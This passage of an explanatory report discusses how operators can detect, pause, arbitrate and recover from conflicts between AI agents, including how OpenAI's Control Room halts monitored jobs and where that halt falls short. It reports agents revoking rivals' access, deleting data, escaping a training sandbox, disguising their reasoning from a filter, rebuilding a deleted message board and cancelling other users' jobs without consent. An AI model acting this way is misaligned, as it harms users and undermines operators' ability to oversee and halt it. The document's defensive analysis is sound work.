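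But the teams shared a goal and had no rivals, so these results don't show that a safety lead could stop a feud. Two agents that are already fighting might see an agent that can change any file as a third attacker. Leadership also doesn't help with every kind of work. When Anthropic named one agent in its game project chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, the results hardly changed.

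### At the first clash

In Anthropic's contest over a shared backend, successful truces began when agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. An operator can tell them this after the first reversal, before any agent has written a kill script. The operator should take this information from its own records, because agents can be too trusting of each other. Anthropic had agents make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the share of correct decisions fell to 62% for the Sonnet models, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. The main drawback of sharing instructions is that it can reveal confidential information, especially when the agents work for different companies.

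Agents also have to read what they receive. In the group orders that Paliskara and colleagues studied, one user might ask for only a side dish, or offer to pay more so that others could pay less. In at least 94% of cases, this request reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Agents that had seen the request honoured it 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for agents that hadn't.

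Agents honoured about 47% of requests overall, based on the midpoint of each range. If they had read every request first, and if reading were the whole cause of the difference, the figure would have risen to 62%. That is a substantial gain for a rule that takes a few seconds to follow, but more than a third of requests would still have gone unmet. Written house rules against overriding other users helped less than the researchers hoped, and the overrides continued. The check that blocked checkout worked better, probably because the software enforced it whether or not the agent remembered the rule.

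Communication doesn't always help, though. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents resolved 81% of cases when they couldn't message each other and 70% when they could. Even without messages, they had shared patient notes, which may have contained most of what they needed to know. An operator who adds a message channel should check that it improves the outcome.

Agents can also be more forgiving at this stage, as in generous tit-for-tat. For example, an operator could instruct an agent on a server that if its change disappears, it should look for a reason and wait ten minutes before restoring the change. The instruction should make an exception for urgent services, because ten minutes is a long time if customers can't pay. A hostile agent could also exploit the delay, so it makes sense to limit forgiveness to acts that somebody can undo.

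### Slowing or pausing a retaliation loop

Slowing a conflict gives people more time to intervene, but the conflict still escalates. If a loop like the booksellers' runs once a second and needs 51 cycles to do serious damage, limiting it to one cycle a minute would extend the time before that damage from 51 seconds to 51 minutes.

An operator can also stop escalation by blocking some of the hostile replies. Three agents can escalate without limit if each hostile act triggers an average of 0.6 hostile acts from each of the other two, or 1.2 in total. If the operator pauses one agent, each act by either of the others triggers an average of only 0.6, and the conflict dies out. Blocking half of all hostile replies has the same effect, because each act then triggers an average of 0.3 from each of the other two agents. Blocking replies lets all three agents continue their ordinary work but, unlike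 a pause, requires a monitor that can recognise a hostile reply.

Pausing the agents helps only if somebody uses the pause to change something, such as the instructions, the permissions or the shared resource. Scripts don't calm down during a pause the way people might, so without a change they will resume with the same instructions and the same causes of conflict. The 2010 trading halt lasted only five seconds, but that gave other traders time to place new orders.

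A pause can also favour whichever agent acted last. In the payment-form log, a pause would leave the form working at 9:05 but broken at 9:07. If agents learn that a monitor pauses every conflict at the third reversal, they have a reason to make that reversal themselves. The operator can reduce this advantage by choosing which state to hold during the pause, regardless of who acted last. The best choice is usually the state in which waiting does the least harm, which here is the old version of the program unless the update fixes a serious security hole.

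### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model and can stop the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
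3. The next time the job requests output from the model, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run.
4. If somebody has stopped the job, the system refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache in the permission check, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers, so research stops instead of continuing unsupervised.

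Deciding whether to intervene can take much longer than the halt itself. In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described procedures that gave monitoring tools 30 minutes to alert staff after detecting concerning activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the training run. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, the halt accounts for about 1% of the total delay. 凤凰网 reported in November that the monitor can also pause a job directly if the risk is high enough, which avoids the wait for staff.

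Here is how both versions would perform in some of the conflicts described so far, if the halt could reach every party:

| Conflict | Time from a usable alarm to serious harm | Automatic decision | Staff decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent considers revoking a rival's access, then does so with one command | Seconds | Too slow | Too slow |
| The payment-form feud, from the permission change to the lockout | 2 minutes | In time | Too slow |
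| The attack on Hugging Face, from the alert on 27 June | 14 days | In time | In time |
| The booksellers' price spiral | Weeks | In time | In time |

The halt is therefore most useful for conflicts that last between about a minute and an hour, provided no person has to approve it. For faster conflicts, the operator has to rely on permissions, because two scripts that undo each other's work every second can complete 35 rounds before the halt takes effect.

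Refusing a model's next request doesn't end a script that the agent has already started, so an operator also needs to stop each agent's background processes. Since the delay can vary by up to 35 seconds, one agent may stop well before the other, leaving the other running alone on the server. Suspending the shared server first would avoid both problems, but it would interrupt everyone who uses it.

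Control Room covers research jobs, while OpenAI handles its services for customers separately. A company that runs agents on those services would need its own way to halt them and should test it regularly. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September.

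### Arbiters

An arbiter can end a dispute that the parties would otherwise prolong, and it may see facts that they don't. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were divided among the agents. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, and an arbiter that can read every party's instructions is in a similar position.

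An intervention also needs to address the step that causes the trouble. In the shared research budget, a lead helped even when it could only give advice, because no agent had been ranking the jobs. In the group orders, Paliskara and colleagues let only one agent check out, and this did no better than rerunning the failed attempts. That agent could still place the order before reading the messages.

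Some of the best evidence that impartial arbiters can limit conflict comes from monkeys. In a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques, a few powerful animals broke up fights without taking sides. When Jessica Flack and colleagues temporarily removed the most important of these animals, the remaining macaques formed smaller, less diverse and less integrated social networks (*Policing Stabilizes Construction of Social Niches in Primates*, 2006). An earlier analysis of the same group found more aggression and less reconciliation while the policing animals were absent. Policing was infrequent, so a small number of interventions, or perhaps the mere presence of the policing animals, had a large effect.

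In *Control of Finite Critical Behaviour in a Small-Scale Social System*, Daniels, Krakauer and Flack (2017) used records of fights among 48 macaques to estimate how far the society was from a critical point, near which small changes in individual behaviour can greatly change the size of fights. The society was close to that point, and some individuals affected its distance from it more than others. Among agents close to a critical point, restraining an influential one just enough to lower the branching ratio from 0.95 to 0.9 would halve the expected length of a feud.

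The comparison with agents is limited, since macaques recognise one another and remember past fights, while two agents may meet only once. The police were also much stronger than the animals they separated, so they risked little by stepping in. An arbiter among AI agents needs a similar advantage, such as control of the server from an account that neither party can change. But a mistake by such a powerful arbiter can do a lot of damage, and an arbiter running the same model as the parties may well share their misunderstanding. It is safer to let the arbiter pause agents and propose a settlement, and to leave permanent decisions to a person.

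### Concessions by one side

An operator who controls only one of the agents can't pause the other, but may still be able to end the conflict. Suppose each agent responds to a hostile act with one that is 1.2 times as severe. Multiplying the two ratios gives a loop gain of 1.44, so the conflict grows. If one agent instead responds with acts half as severe as those it receives, the loop gain falls to 0.6 and the conflict fades, even if the other agent doesn't change. Any ratio below 1/1.2, or about 0.83, would be enough.

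The psychologist Charles Osgood developed a strategy for de-escalating the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession, carries it out as promised and invites the other to respond in kind. It makes several concessions even if the other side doesn't respond at first, but keeps its ability to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the first side can offer slightly more. The announcement is important because an unexplained concession can look like weakness or a trick.

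Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested parts of the strategy in the following decades, mostly by having people play a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. Players generally cooperated more when the opponent announced cooperative moves and then made them. Outside the laboratory, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni pointed to 1963, when President Kennedy suspended nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the Soviet Union responded with gestures of its own. The two countries and Britain signed a partial test ban that August. This is a single case, and both sides had other reasons to want a treaty after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

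An agent could concede by sending a message such as, "I have removed my script and will not restore the old version for 30 minutes. Please tell me why you need the new one." This would probably work best in a feud that began with a misunderstanding. It would fail against an agent instructed to take over the server whatever anyone else does, so the operator should concede only what it can take back. Agents may also need explicit instructions to concede, since none of the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises ever did.

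### After serious harm

Once agents have destroyed data or locked each other out, the operator has to remove their access from outside the system they are fighting over. The operator should remove every agent's access at nearly the same time, because removing only one agent leaves the other in control of the system. The operator also has to revoke the agents' spare login keys and stop their background scripts.

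Removing access can escalate a conflict. An agent that can't log in may treat the failure as another obstacle, or as an attack by its rival. Some of Anthropic's maths agents disguised their reasoning when they blamed a filter for their losses, and OpenAI's agents rebuilt their deleted message board. Neither case shows how often this happens, but both suggest that an operator should confirm that the agents have no other way in before relying on a lockout. Telling the agents that a human has stopped the task may also help, because it gives them less reason to blame each other.

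The operator can then save the logs that show what happened and restore the system from a saved copy. Restoring everything may do more damage than the feud. If the last copy of the payment server dates from 9:00 and the feud ended at 9:11, a full restoration would also erase the record of every payment that customers made in those 11 minutes. Restoring only the program, the permissions and the deleted account would be better. More frequent copies reduce the loss but take up more storage, and they may include the agents' hostile scripts.

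Before restarting the agents, the operator also has to change their instructions and delete any hostile notes they kept about each other. Otherwise, the conflict will probably start again within minutes.

A company can do much less when its agents are in conflict with another company's than when it runs all the agents involved. It can stop its own agent and block the other agent from its systems, but it can't restore data on the other company's servers. Reid and colleagues describe this as the limit of an organisation's unilateral reach. Companies that expect their agents to interact should therefore agree beforehand on who may pause a shared service and who keeps the backups.

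### Whether to let agents settle it themselves

Frequent intervention might weaken agents' ability to settle conflicts on their own. Nearly all of Mythos 5's conflicts in Anthropic's contest ended in a truce, and a monitor that paused every episode at the first kill script would have interrupted most of those settlements. The macaques are some evidence against this, since they reconciled less often when the police were absent. But their police stepped in only occasionally, and a monitor that interrupts every disagreement may have a different effect.

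Stopping conflicts between AI agents could make them worse at negotiating, depending on what they carry over from one conflict to the next. A model usually doesn't learn from a single job, so one pause won't have this effect. It might if developers later train the model on logs in which a monitor always ended the argument, or if the agents' saved notes record that somebody else will fix any damage. A reasonable compromise is to give agents limited time to resolve conflicts over reversible changes, and to intervene at once when an agent tries to delete data or remove another's access.

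Agents that settle a conflict themselves may reach a truce by dropping their users' instructions, as the losers of the Mythos 5 tournaments did. They may also negotiate based on things their users never said. In the group orders and bookings, Paliskara and colleagues found at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 teams' attempts and 53% of Sonnet 5 teams'. However, they used a language model to identify these claims and didn't check its judgments against people's.

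A truce can produce a good result for the group and still be unfair to some users. In the shared research budget scenario, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent several times per run. Runs with this interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it, but some users lost work they hadn't agreed to give up. Agents should therefore treat a truce as temporary until the users who would lose by it have agreed, and keep a copy of whatever it would replace.
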